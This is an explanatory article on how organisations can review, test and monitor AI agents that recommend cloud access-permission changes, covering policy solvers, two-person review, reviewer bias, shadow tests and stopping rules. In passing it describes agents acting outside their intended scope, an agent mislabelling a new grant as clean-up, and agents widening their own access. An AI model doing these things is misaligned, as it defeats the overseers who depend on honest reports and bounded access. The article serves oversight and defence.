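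Access across accounts causes a similar problem. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bucket called Photo in one account and a role called Ace in another. The bucket's policy grants access to Ace's whole account. If an administrator of that account also gives Ace a policy that allows reading the bucket, Ace can read it. A check of the bucket's policy alone would wrongly report that Ace can't, because that policy names only the account.

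Barnett and colleagues built a tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that works out the combined effect of all the relevant policies. It gave the same answer as AWS's real authorization system in all of about 1,500 test cases. The tests also found two cases that AWS's documentation described incompletely, so a person or model relying on it might have got them wrong. Half of the queries took less than 182 milliseconds. One team at Amazon uses the tool before changing the limits that apply across its organisation, to check that the change neither allows forbidden access nor blocks access that applications need.

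When the paper came out, only Amazon teams could use the tool. Customers have had a partial alternative since June 2025, when AWS added findings that show which of an organisation's own users and roles can reach a chosen resource. AWS says these findings account for organisation-wide limits. But they describe existing access, so they would reveal a bad change only after somebody had made it.

Chains of roles are even harder to check. On AWS, a principal with the right permission can take on another role and use its access. An agent might recommend letting the monthly summary program take on a role called `archive-reader` in another account. Comparing the program's old and new policies shows one new action, the right to take on that role. It doesn't show what `archive-reader` can do, or that `archive-reader` can itself take on an administrator's role. The program can also gain access without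 any change to its own policy, if it can already take on `archive-reader` and an agent widens that role. Before approving either change, somebody has to check every role the program could reach through the chain.

### A correct proof of the wrong limit

The limit can be wrong even when the solver covers every relevant policy. A list that forbids stopping or deleting the audit log may leave out `cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors`, an action that changes which events the log records. An agent's policy could then pass the check and still let its holder hide what they do. In the `reports` bucket example, the limit requires finance staff to be on the office network. If the office's guest Wi-Fi uses the same network, someone in the waiting room can use an employee's stolen password to reach the bucket, even though the solver has correctly proved that the policy stays within the limit.

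## Review by a second person

A solver can prove that a change stays within a limit, but not that the limit is right. Many organisations therefore also require two-person review, in which no change takes effect until a second authorised person approves it. This works only if the second person catches mistakes the first one missed, but people who review access tend to approve nearly everything.

### Separation of duties and dual authorisation

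The usual reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as SP 800-53. Its control AC-5 covers separation of duties, dividing a sensitive process among several people so that nobody can carry it out alone. An organisation has to document which duties it separates and grant access in a way that keeps them separate. NIST's guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, adds that the people who administer access shouldn't also administer auditing. Otherwise an administrator could grant herself access and then delete the record of it.

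Control AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve each individual action it covers before the system carries it out, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Each organisation chooses which actions need dual approval. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. NIST's summary of the August 2025 revision lists no changes to either control.

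Separation of duties also restricts what an agent should recommend. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) gives the example of an accountant who can both record and approve expenses, and so could pay herself for expenses that never happened. Her work might require both permissions, so an agent that looks only for unneeded access could recommend giving her both. An organisation can list combinations of permissions that nobody may hold and have a program check each proposal against the list.

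### Whether an agent can be one of the two

NIST uses the word "individuals", and *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, its control on changes to systems, requires both individuals to have the expertise to determine whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. Both are also accountable for the change. An agent might have the expertise for some changes, but it can't be accountable, because it has no job to lose and nobody can hold it legally responsible.

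If an agent drafts a change and one administrator approves it, only one person has authorised it, so dual authorisation requires another administrator. The person who asked the agent for the change can be one of the two, but only if they have authority over the access and have examined the draft. If an engineer prompts an agent and then approves the result from a second account, a different person must still approve it.

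Recording who approved a change doesn't guarantee much accountability. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger et al., 2024) argues that reviewers are often responsible for more decisions than a person can handle. When they give up and accept the system's preselected answers, the people who chose those answers share the responsibility. With an agent, that would include whoever set it up and decided how many recommendations each reviewer receives.

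### Approval steps in current tools

With privileged-access tools, an administrator typically requests a powerful role for a few hours and gives a reason, a colleague approves the request, and the role expires afterwards. The colleague approves the use of the role but usually doesn't see the changes made with it. If the administrator uses the role to apply an agent's draft, the administrator may be the only person who has reviewed that draft. For a change to get two-person review, the second person has to approve that exact change.

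Access reviews take place after access has been granted. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes reviews with up to three stages, each with its own reviewers. The system can also recommend decisions, based on whether a user has signed in within 30 days or has access that colleagues lack. A reviewer who presses the button to accept recommendations without selecting any users accepts them for everyone not yet reviewed. This saves a lot of time, but a second stage adds little if its reviewers also accept the recommendations in bulk.

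Mistaken revocations can be awkward to reverse. Okta's *Security access reviews* explains that reviewers can restore access they revoked, but only while the review is open. An auditor who needs the access once a year may discover the loss months later and have to request access again.

### Why reviewers keep most of the access they see

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who review access permissions, as part of a field study of 19 practitioners. They struggled with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. A reviewer needs to know who the user is, what the user's job involves, what each permission allows, and how the policy developed. Jaferian followed the field study with a survey of 49 practitioners, reported in *User-centered design of identity and access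 management systems*.

Jaferian and colleagues then designed a new review screen, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in a 340-person test. AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks. Accuracy improved in one task and got worse in another, so the new screen mostly saved time.

Groll's dissertation includes a study, first published in 2021, of a real review at a European organisation with more than 15,000 employees. In the review, 855 people had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and left the rest undecided.

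Baumer and colleagues asked ten IAM experts how much access in medium and large organisations is excessive, and their estimates averaged 22.8%. If that were true of Groll's organisation, about 16,300 of its permissions would have been excessive, and the reviewers, who removed 887, would have caught at most one in 18 of them. But the estimate is only opinion, and this organisation held reviews every quarter, so it may have had much less excess than most. Schira (2018) points out in *Rethinking User Access Certifications* that a very low removal rate can mean either excellent controls or tired reviewers.

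There is more direct evidence that some of the approvals were wrong. Groll and the other researchers trained a model on each reviewer's decisions, then had the models vote on other reviewers' decisions. For one application with 34,744 approvals, they set the software to flag only the most doubtful. It flagged 33, and experts from the organisation and its IT security partner confirmed that 30 were mistakes. In one case, a manager had marked two employees' permissions for removal because the employees had left the company. A system administrator who didn't know this approved four other permissions for the same two people.

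Reviewers also have more to lose from revoking than from approving. Baumer and colleagues point out that the reviewer alone is responsible for a mistaken revocation, while everyone who approved the same access in earlier reviews shares the blame for a mistaken approval.

### What a preselected answer does

Baumer and colleagues tested whether preselected answers change these decisions. They recruited 102 participants at a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, and asked them to review 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a one-page description of the teams' work contained enough information to decide every case. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of 34. The system preselected "keep" for every permission in one group, "revoke" for every permission in another, and nothing in the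 third.

The published averages imply roughly these results per person:

| Preselected answer | Correct revocations (of 80) | Mistaken revocations (of 80) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 59 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Revoke | 64 | 13 | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "revoke" produced about ten more revocations per person, and about half of those extra revocations were mistaken. One participant in that group revoked everything, which accounts for about two of the five extra mistakes per person. The difference in the number of revocations was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy weren't.

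The balance would probably be worse in a real organisation, where less of the access is excessive. If 22.8% of 1,000 permissions were excessive and reviewers behaved as they did in the test, preselecting "revoke" would lead to about 13 more correct revocations and 50 more mistaken ones.

A preselected answer acts much like an agent's recommendation, since the reviewer can accept it without doing anything. To see the effect of bad recommendations, Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right. When it was right, participants failed to revoke about 16 of the 80 excessive permissions and mistakenly revoked seven needed ones. When it was wrong, those numbers rose to 21 and 13. Most participants overrode most of the wrong answers, and the researchers conclude that reviewers still make the final decision.

 

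An agent could well influence reviewers more than the preselected answer influenced participants in the test. That answer was the same for every permission and came with no reasons, so participants had little cause to trust it. An agent tailors its answer to each permission, explains it, and may be right most of the time. Participants also had a page that settled every case, which real reviewers lack. People accept far more wrong advice when spotting the mistake takes specialist knowledge.

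### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of bad changes. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the changes that got past the first, so 4% get through. If the second always copies the first, 20% get through and the extra review has achieved nothing. For anything in between, let *m* be the share that each reviewer misses alone and *c* the share of cases in which the second copies the first. The share that gets through is then

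*m* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*).

With *m* at 20% and *c* at one half, it is 12%.

The 4% figure also depends on both reviewers being able to notice the same mistakes. An organisation might pair an employee's manager, who knows the job, with a security administrator, who knows what the permissions do. This is sensible, but if only the manager can tell that the employee no longer needs the access, the administrator's approval doesn't provide a second check on that, and a manager who misses 20% of such mistakes lets 20% through rather than 4%.

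Requiring a second reviewer also blocks more good changes. If either reviewer can refuse a change, and each independently refuses 5% of the good ones by mistake, nearly 10% of good changes are refused. For urgent fixes, an organisation may prefer to grant the access for a few hours and have the second person review it before it becomes permanent.

### What hospitals have learned about double-checking

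Nobody seems to have measured how independent two access reviewers are. Many hospitals have a similar problem because they require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, each nurse compares the medicine with the prescription without hearing the other's answer first.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three studies as good, and two of those compared error rates. An observational study in Finland found fewer errors with a double check. The other, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, planted two errors:

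| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

The two groups in the simulation handled different medicines, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, the one that was double-checked. Koyama and colleagues also found that only three of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent, so weak results could mean that double-checking doesn't work or that nurses weren't really doing it. A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that it was independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed in its reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, that good studies were scarce, but it still supported using double checks selectively.

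*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (March 2026) reports another simulation trial, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' mistakes had been fully independent, pairs would have caught about 89%. The formula gives the observed result if the second nurse copies the first about half the time.

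Copying may not be the cause, since the trial told the nurses to check separately. They seem to have tried less hard when someone else was also going to check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. For them, double checking brought no clear benefit (67.0% of errors caught, against 73.0% with a single check). Among experienced nurses, double checking raised the rate from 63.2% to 82.5%, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were fully independent.

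The percentages don't transfer to access control, because a nurse can compare the label with a written prescription, but there is rarely a written record of what an employee needs to access. A program can do most of the comparing in permission work, which leaves the reviewer with the harder task of judging what the employee needs. The drop in effort probably does transfer, because it comes from knowing that somebody else will check. Koyama and colleagues also mention junior nurses who don't correct senior ones, and an administrator could find it just as hard to refuse a change that a manager has already approved. It seems wise to choose a second reviewer who doesn't report to the first.

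### Seeing the agent's verdict first

An agent that screens other people's requests can act as an extra reviewer. If the agent and a person each miss 20% of bad requests, between 4% and 20% get through, depending on how often the person copies the agent.

Review catches fewer bad changes when the agent writes the change itself. The agent has already failed to recognise any bad change it proposes, so its approval adds no protection and the person is the only reviewer. Suppose the person would miss 20% of these changes working alone. If they see the agent's verdict first and accept it without checking in 30% of cases, they miss those plus 20% of the remaining 70%, or 44% in total. Adding a second person who works the same way reduces this to about 19%, if the two people's errors are independent. If both people judge the change before seeing the verdict, they miss 4%.

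Asking another model to review the draft is easy, but both models may miss the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 bad changes, and 15 of those involve a kind of exception that both models misread. The second model can catch most of the other five, but about 15 still get through, and a third model that misreads the same exception wouldn't catch them either. Using models from different companies may not solve this. In the photo-sharing project that Mostofa and colleagues tested, models from several companies agreed on a rule that was broader than the developers' own.

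A model can also learn a blind spot from the people it is supposed to check. In the first version of Groll's software, the models voted to keep almost every permission because nearly all the decisions they had learned from were approvals. The votes became useful only after the researchers gave more weight to models trained on decisions about similar employees and permissions.

### A procedure for reviewing an agent's changes

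To stay independent of the agent, a reviewer should form a judgement before reading its argument:

1. The person who needs the access, or the owner of the program that needs it, writes down what the work requires before the agent drafts anything.
2. The reviewer sees this stated need alongside the access difference, which a program has computed from the policies. The system preselects no answer and hides the agent's verdict and reasons.
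3. The reviewer approves the change, refuses it or asks for more information, and gives a reason.
4. The system then shows the agent's explanation. The reviewer may change the decision, and the system records both versions.
5. If the change needs another approver, that person follows the same steps without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

Nobody appears to have tested this order on permission changes, and it takes longer than approving a summary. Its fourth step preserves some of the agent's benefit, since the agent may have found something the reviewer overlooked, such as access through another role. The record of changed decisions also shows how often the agent's explanation led a reviewer to correct a mistake and how often it led one to abandon the right answer.

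Requiring a written reason doesn't ensure that people think about their decision. One expert interviewed by Baumer and colleagues had tried it, and a user entered question marks in every box. A more specific question, such as which folders the change opens and to whom, would be harder to answer without examining the change.

#### Limiting the number of changes

The review also needs a limit on volume. Six participants in the preselection test finished in six minutes or less, about two seconds per permission. Each participant's score was the average of the share of needed access that remained and the share of unneeded access that was blocked. The six fast reviewers averaged 77.1%, below the 87.2% they would have scored by leaving every permission alone. Across all participants, taking longer wasn't associated with better decisions, so the limit should prevent rushing without assuming that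 slow reviewers are careful.

No study gives the right number of changes for a reviewer to check per day. If a proper check takes five minutes and a reviewer has an hour a day for this work, they can check 12. An agent can easily produce more than that, and the rest should wait for review rather than take effect automatically. For periodic access reviews, Schira suggests spreading out the work by reviewing access when someone's role changes, and by checking high-risk access quarterly but read-only access once a year.

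#### Planting known mistakes

An organisation can find out what reviewers miss by adding changes that it knows to be bad and counting how many they catch. Companies that pay people to label data already test them on items with known correct labels, which Groll calls gold labels. The planted changes should resemble the agent's real drafts and include plausible explanations. Somebody other than the reviewers should prepare them, and the system must block them even if everyone approves. The organisation also has to count how many good changes the reviewers refuse, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

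A small number of planted changes gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%. A team can reach 100 sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, although this can hide one reviewer who approves everything.

Giving the same planted changes to both reviewers also measures their independence. If each misses 20 of 100, about four changes missed by both would suggest the second review is working as intended, while 18 would mean it adds almost nothing. The same test works for a person paired with an agent, or for two models.

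Reviewers' ratings of their own work are easier to collect but are a less reliable measure of accuracy. In the preselection test, people who rated their work higher were generally more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.6. These ratings could help an organisation decide whose decisions to recheck first, but they can't be used to measure what share of bad changes reviewers approved.

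## Deciding what the agent may recommend and measuring its errors

A reviewer can carefully check only a limited number of changes a day, so an organisation must decide which changes an agent may propose and how much checking each kind needs. It must also measure how often the agent is wrong. Official guidance offers limited help with either task because most of it concerns the access that agents themselves hold.

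### What official guidance covers so far

In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie each of its actions to the person who authorised it. The paper leaves these questions open. One of its possible use cases is agents that analyse security information and then take or recommend action, which would include advice on permissions.

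According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a demonstration project. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use instead of "AI".) In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a blog post in a series on agents' identity and authorisation.

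NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems, and plans one version for single agents and another for groups of agents. As of its last update on 20 October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offered a draft outline only for predictive AI.

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. It recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that people should still approve high-impact actions. To apply this to permissions, an organisation first has to work out which changes are low-risk.

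### Step one: sort the changes

The most important properties of a proposed change include its direction, reach and sensitivity. Direction is whether the change grants or removes access. A program should determine this by comparing what the policies allow before and after the change, because deleting a Deny rule can grant access. Reach is how many principals and resources the change affects, and sensitivity is how much harm somebody could do with the access.

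The fourth property, reversibility, is easy to overestimate. An administrator can revoke a grant in a minute, but anyone who copied the customer list in the meantime still has it.

Cloud providers' labels help an organisation judge how sensitive an action is. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, note that AWS classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Reading a press release and reading a payroll file would both get a weight of 1, so the organisation must also label its data by sensitivity.

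Parkinson and colleagues also list combinations that an agent should never hold in one session, such as untrusted content together with sensitive data and a way to send data out. A small change, such as letting a program send email, can complete such a combination, so it makes sense to classify a change by everything the principal would hold afterwards.

The table below matches each class of change with guardrails. The pairings are a judgement based on the evidence about each guardrail, and nobody appears to have tested them as a set.

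| Change | Main risk | What the agent may do | Required guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unused access | A rare but necessary job fails | Draft it | Check that required requests still work; owner's approval; suspension before deletion |
| Time-limited grant to ordinary data | Somebody copies data before the grant ends | Draft it | Check against a ceiling; data owner's approval; an end date that the access system enforces |
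| Permanent grant or rewritten policy | Excess access stays for years | Draft it | Floor and ceiling checks; simulation; one approver, or two for sensitive data |
| Removing a Deny rule or another limit | An old Allow rule takes effect | Draft it | Check of all relevant policies together; two-person review |
| New administrator rights | The holder can grant further access | Draft a time-limited grant only | Ceiling check; two-person review; an end date within hours; an alert on use |
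| Public exposure | Anyone can copy the data | Recommend closing access, never opening it | Automatic block on opening; two-person review of any exception that people write; owner's approval before closing |
| The agent's own access, direct or indirect | The agent supplies the evidence for its own request | Report what it couldn't read | A person's written statement of need; two-person review; comparison of all its access before and after |

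If a change fits two classes, the stricter row should apply. The program that compares the policies should assign the class, because an agent that classified its own changes could label a new grant as clean-up.

Time-limited grants need a limit on renewals, because a one-week grant renewed every week for a year is permanent in practice. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme for agents' own access in which extra authority expires automatically and persistent demand prompts the owner to consider a lasting change. The scheme is untested, but a review prompted by repeated requests would suit people's access too. For example, after the third renewal, the system could send the request through the stricter checks for permanent grants.

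Requiring two reviewers for every recommendation could make their reviews less careful. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people who receive too many approval requests from agents start to click "allow" by reflex, and compares this with attacks that send sign-in prompts until the victim accepts one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Many of those prompts may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness, but it suggests that reviewers who see mostly routine requests will get used to approving them.

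### Step two: run the agent in shadow

In a shadow test, the agent works on real requests but nobody involved in the decisions sees its advice. Administrators carry on as usual, so a bad recommendation does no harm and can't influence them. The test could work like this:

1. The organisation fixes the agent's model, prompt, tools and read access for the length of the test.
2. For each request, the owner of the work writes down what access it needs.
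3. The agent and the administrator each produce a change from the same information. The system stores the agent's version where the administrator can't see it.
4. A program converts both versions into the same format, a list of the access each would add or remove, and labels them A and B at random.
5. Two experts grade each version separately, without knowing who wrote it. A third settles disagreements.

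The common format matters because an agent's neat explanation could identify a recommendation as the agent's or earn it a higher grade than it deserves. The organisation can test the blinding by asking the experts to guess which version came from the agent. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, their grades may partly reflect their opinions of AI.

Complaints can also bias the grading, because only the administrator's change takes effect and only that change can produce a complaint. If the experts hear about complaints, they will discover more of the administrators' under-grants than of the agent's. They should grade both versions on the evidence available before the change and count any later discoveries separately.

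Some classes of change are so rare that waiting for new cases would take too long, but the organisation can test the agent on old ones. It then has to restore the policies and staff directory as they were before the administrator decided each case. Otherwise the agent may find the decision already in force and copy it.

The experts should count over-grants and under-grants separately and give each a weight for harm. Suppose they grade 300 cases and the organisation has decided beforehand that a minor over-grant counts for 1 point, an under-grant for 2 and a serious over-grant for 50:

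| Invented results | Agent | Administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Minor over-grants | 12 | 40 |
| Under-grants | 30 | 15 |
| Serious over-grants | 3 | 1 |
| All errors | 45 | 56 |
| Points for harm | 222 | 120 |

The agent makes fewer errors but does nearly twice the harm. The organisation has to base the weights on its own estimate of its losses. Parkinson and colleagues' weights of 1, 3 and 9 are unsuitable because they describe how much an operation can change, and the researchers say the resulting cost doesn't estimate loss.

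A shadow test doesn't measure how people respond to the agent's advice, so an agent that does well in one should move on to a limited live trial in which the system randomly chooses which requests come with advice. Blind grading works in the live trial too. The trial should start with the lower-risk classes, with all their guardrails in place.

### Step three: size the test

The difference between three serious errors and one in the invented results could easily be chance. Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If an agent makes no serious error in *n* representative cases, the highest true error rate *p* that still fits the result at 95% confidence is the solution of

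(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

At any higher rate, a run of *n* cases with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time. The answer is close to 3 divided by *n*:

| Cases with no serious error | True rate could still be as high as | Serious errors a year at that rate, with 200 suggestions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 228 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

A pilot with 30 clean cases is thus compatible with serious errors in almost one in ten suggestions. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If one serious error turns up among 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the organisation would need a total of 473 cases with no further serious errors to bring it back to 1%.

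The calculation assumes that the experts notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2% even when they find none in 300 cases.

It also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Results from 300 requests to remove an unused role are very little evidence of how the agent will handle requests for new administrator rights, and 300 versions of one request amount to little more than one case. If the organisation divides 300 cases evenly among six classes, each class has only 50, and finding no errors in a class is consistent with an error rate as high as 5.8%.

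The rarest classes of request may be impossible to test adequately. A company that handles five requests for administrator rights a month would need five years to collect 300. Using old cases can shorten the wait, but these may not be representative if policies and systems have changed too much. For these classes, the organisation has to rely on guardrails and keep the agent's role small, even if it scores well on tests.

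Showing that the agent reduces errors takes more cases than many pilots have. Suppose administrators make errors in 10% of changes without advice and 5% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a live trial needs about 435 changes with advice and 435 without. At 200 changes a month, the trial would take more than four months. A shadow test often needs fewer cases, because the agent and the administrators work on the same ones.

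### Step four: count the errors as well as the rate

An agent makes changes easier to propose, so an organisation will probably make more of them. Suppose administrators make 200 changes a month with a 10% error rate, which gives 20 errors. If the agent halves the error rate to 5% but the number of changes doubles to 400, there are still 20 errors. At 600 changes, there would be 30 errors a month, and the organisation would be worse off despite the lower error rate.

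Over-grants also accumulate. If all 20 monthly errors are over-grants and nobody finds them, 240 will be in force after a year.

The extra changes may do some good. If the additional 200 are removals and 190 of them are correct, the organisation has got rid of 190 over-grants that would otherwise have stayed. A fair evaluation therefore compares the total excess and missing access at the end of the period, with and without the agent. Counting only errors would penalise an agent for clearing a backlog that administrators had never had time to address.

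#### One public exposure against many small gains

Suppose a company makes 200 access changes a month, or 2,400 a year, and counts each minor over-grant as one point of harm. Without the agent, 10% of changes include a minor over-grant, which adds up to 240 points a year. The agent cuts the rate to 5%, which prevents 120 points of harm a year.

Once in every 10,000 changes, the agent also proposes a policy that opens customer records to the public, and a reviewer approves it. For simplicity, this example assumes administrators never do this on their own. The company expects 0.24 such exposures a year, or about one every four years. If it counts each exposure as 5,000 points, the expected harm is 1,200 points a year, ten times what the agent saves.

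A shadow test would almost certainly miss this fault. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 3% in 300 cases and 26% in 3,000. The monthly error rate would not reveal it either, because in most years the agent would look twice as accurate as the people it advises.

The company can solve this problem with an automatic check instead of a better agent. If the check blocks 99% of the exposures, the expected harm falls to 12 points a year and the agent saves 108 points overall. If the check blocks 90%, the agent breaks even.

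The result depends on the invented weight of 5,000, and organisations will disagree about how harmful a public exposure is. They can instead calculate the weight at which the decision would change, which here is 500. Without the check, the agent is worth using only if a public exposure is less than 500 times as harmful as a minor over-grant, which seems implausible for a company that holds customer records.

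### Step five: set the rules for live use

#### Logging

The organisation can't measure errors in live use unless it can reconstruct each recommendation. It should therefore log the request, the agent's version, the time the agent collected its data, the policy it proposed, its explanation, the results of the checks, and each reviewer's decision. The log should also link to any later correction, which is often the first evidence of a mistake. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

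The agent also needs its own identity. NIST warns in *Back to the Future* that people commonly let agents use their personal credentials, which makes it hard to establish who did what. If an agent works through an administrator's account, the log will show its drafts as the administrator's work, and nobody will be able to calculate separate error rates for the agent and the administrator.

Many organisations don't seem ready for this. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% claimed to know how their AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Zorz discusses the results with an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions.

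SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a smaller survey of 202 IT and security leaders, which the research firm EMA conducted for Cequence Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents. 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they enforced least privilege, so at least 61% must have been confident without enforcing it. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* adds that 65% reported an agent acting outside its intended scope.

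The sample included organisations that were only evaluating agents (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*), so some answers may describe plans or pilots. Another vendor's survey had similar findings. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and found that fewer than half of the security chiefs could confidently say what their agents can access or what they are authorised to do.

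All three surveys rely on what executives believe about their own organisations, and two of them come from companies that sell a remedy. The surveys also mainly cover agents that take actions themselves. An agent that only recommends is easier to audit, as long as every proposal goes through one queue.

#### Expiry and rollback

Every grant the agent recommends should have an end date or a review date, and the access system should enforce it without relying on the agent. For removals, the organisation can suspend the access first and delete it only after a full business cycle. If a December closing job fails because it needed that access, an administrator can restore the role in minutes instead of rebuilding it from memory.

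Rolling back a mistaken change by restoring an earlier policy file would also undo every correct change made since. The system should instead store the exact access that each recommendation added or removed, so that an administrator can reverse that part alone. The reversal should go through the same checks as any other change. After a mistaken grant, somebody also has to search the access logs to find out whether anyone used it, since withdrawing the permission doesn't recover any data already taken.

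#### Stopping rules

The organisation should write down what will make it suspend the agent before the agent goes live. Once people depend on it, every error will seem to have a special explanation. Reasonable rules might include these:

- If a change opens data to the public, creates an administrator or widens the agent's own access without the required approvals, the organisation suspends the agent for all classes.
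- If any other serious over-grant takes effect on the agent's advice, it suspends that class of change until somebody has found the cause.
- If the queue grows beyond what reviewers can check properly, the agent stops adding to it.
- If reviewers start to miss more of the known mistakes planted in their queue, the organisation reduces the number of changes they see.
- If the error rate in a monthly audit passes a set limit, the agent goes back into shadow.

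The last rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the organisation accepts a 5% error rate and has experts grade a random 100 of the month's approved changes. An agent with that rate will average five errors, but some months will have more. If the threshold for suspension is ten errors, this agent will reach it in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If its error rate doubles to 10%, the chance of reaching the threshold is about 55% in any one month and 80% within two months.

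A lower limit would catch the decline sooner but cause more false alarms. The audit sample must be random and not drawn from complaints, because people mostly complain about having too little access. The experts should also examine some accounts for which the agent recommended no change, because otherwise the audit can't detect excess access that the agent overlooked.

Somebody needs the authority to apply these rules. The Illumio executive, Raghu Nandakumara, told Zorz that the business leader who approved the agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, while the head of security should be responsible for the guardrails, including how quickly the organisation can stop the agent. This division is sensible for permissions too, as long as the head of security can suspend the agent without the business leader's agreement.

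#### When to repeat the test

A test result applies to one version of the agent in one setting. The organisation should repeat the shadow test whenever the model, prompt or policy language changes, or the agent gains or loses a source of information. The policy language matters because, in tests by Mostofa and colleagues, the same models were much less accurate in Rego than in OpenFGA.

A supplier may replace the model behind a product without the customer doing anything. The customer can require notice in the contract and run a small set of graded cases every night to look for sudden changes in the agent's answers.

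Repeating the test can take much less work than the first run. Suppose the organisation has kept 300 graded cases and gives them to the new version. A solver compares the new policies with the old ones and finds that 270 allow exactly the same requests. Those keep their grades, and the experts examine only the other 30. Some of the cases should be new each time, because if the team has spent months adjusting the prompt until the agent passes the same 300 cases, passing them no longer supports the 1% limit.
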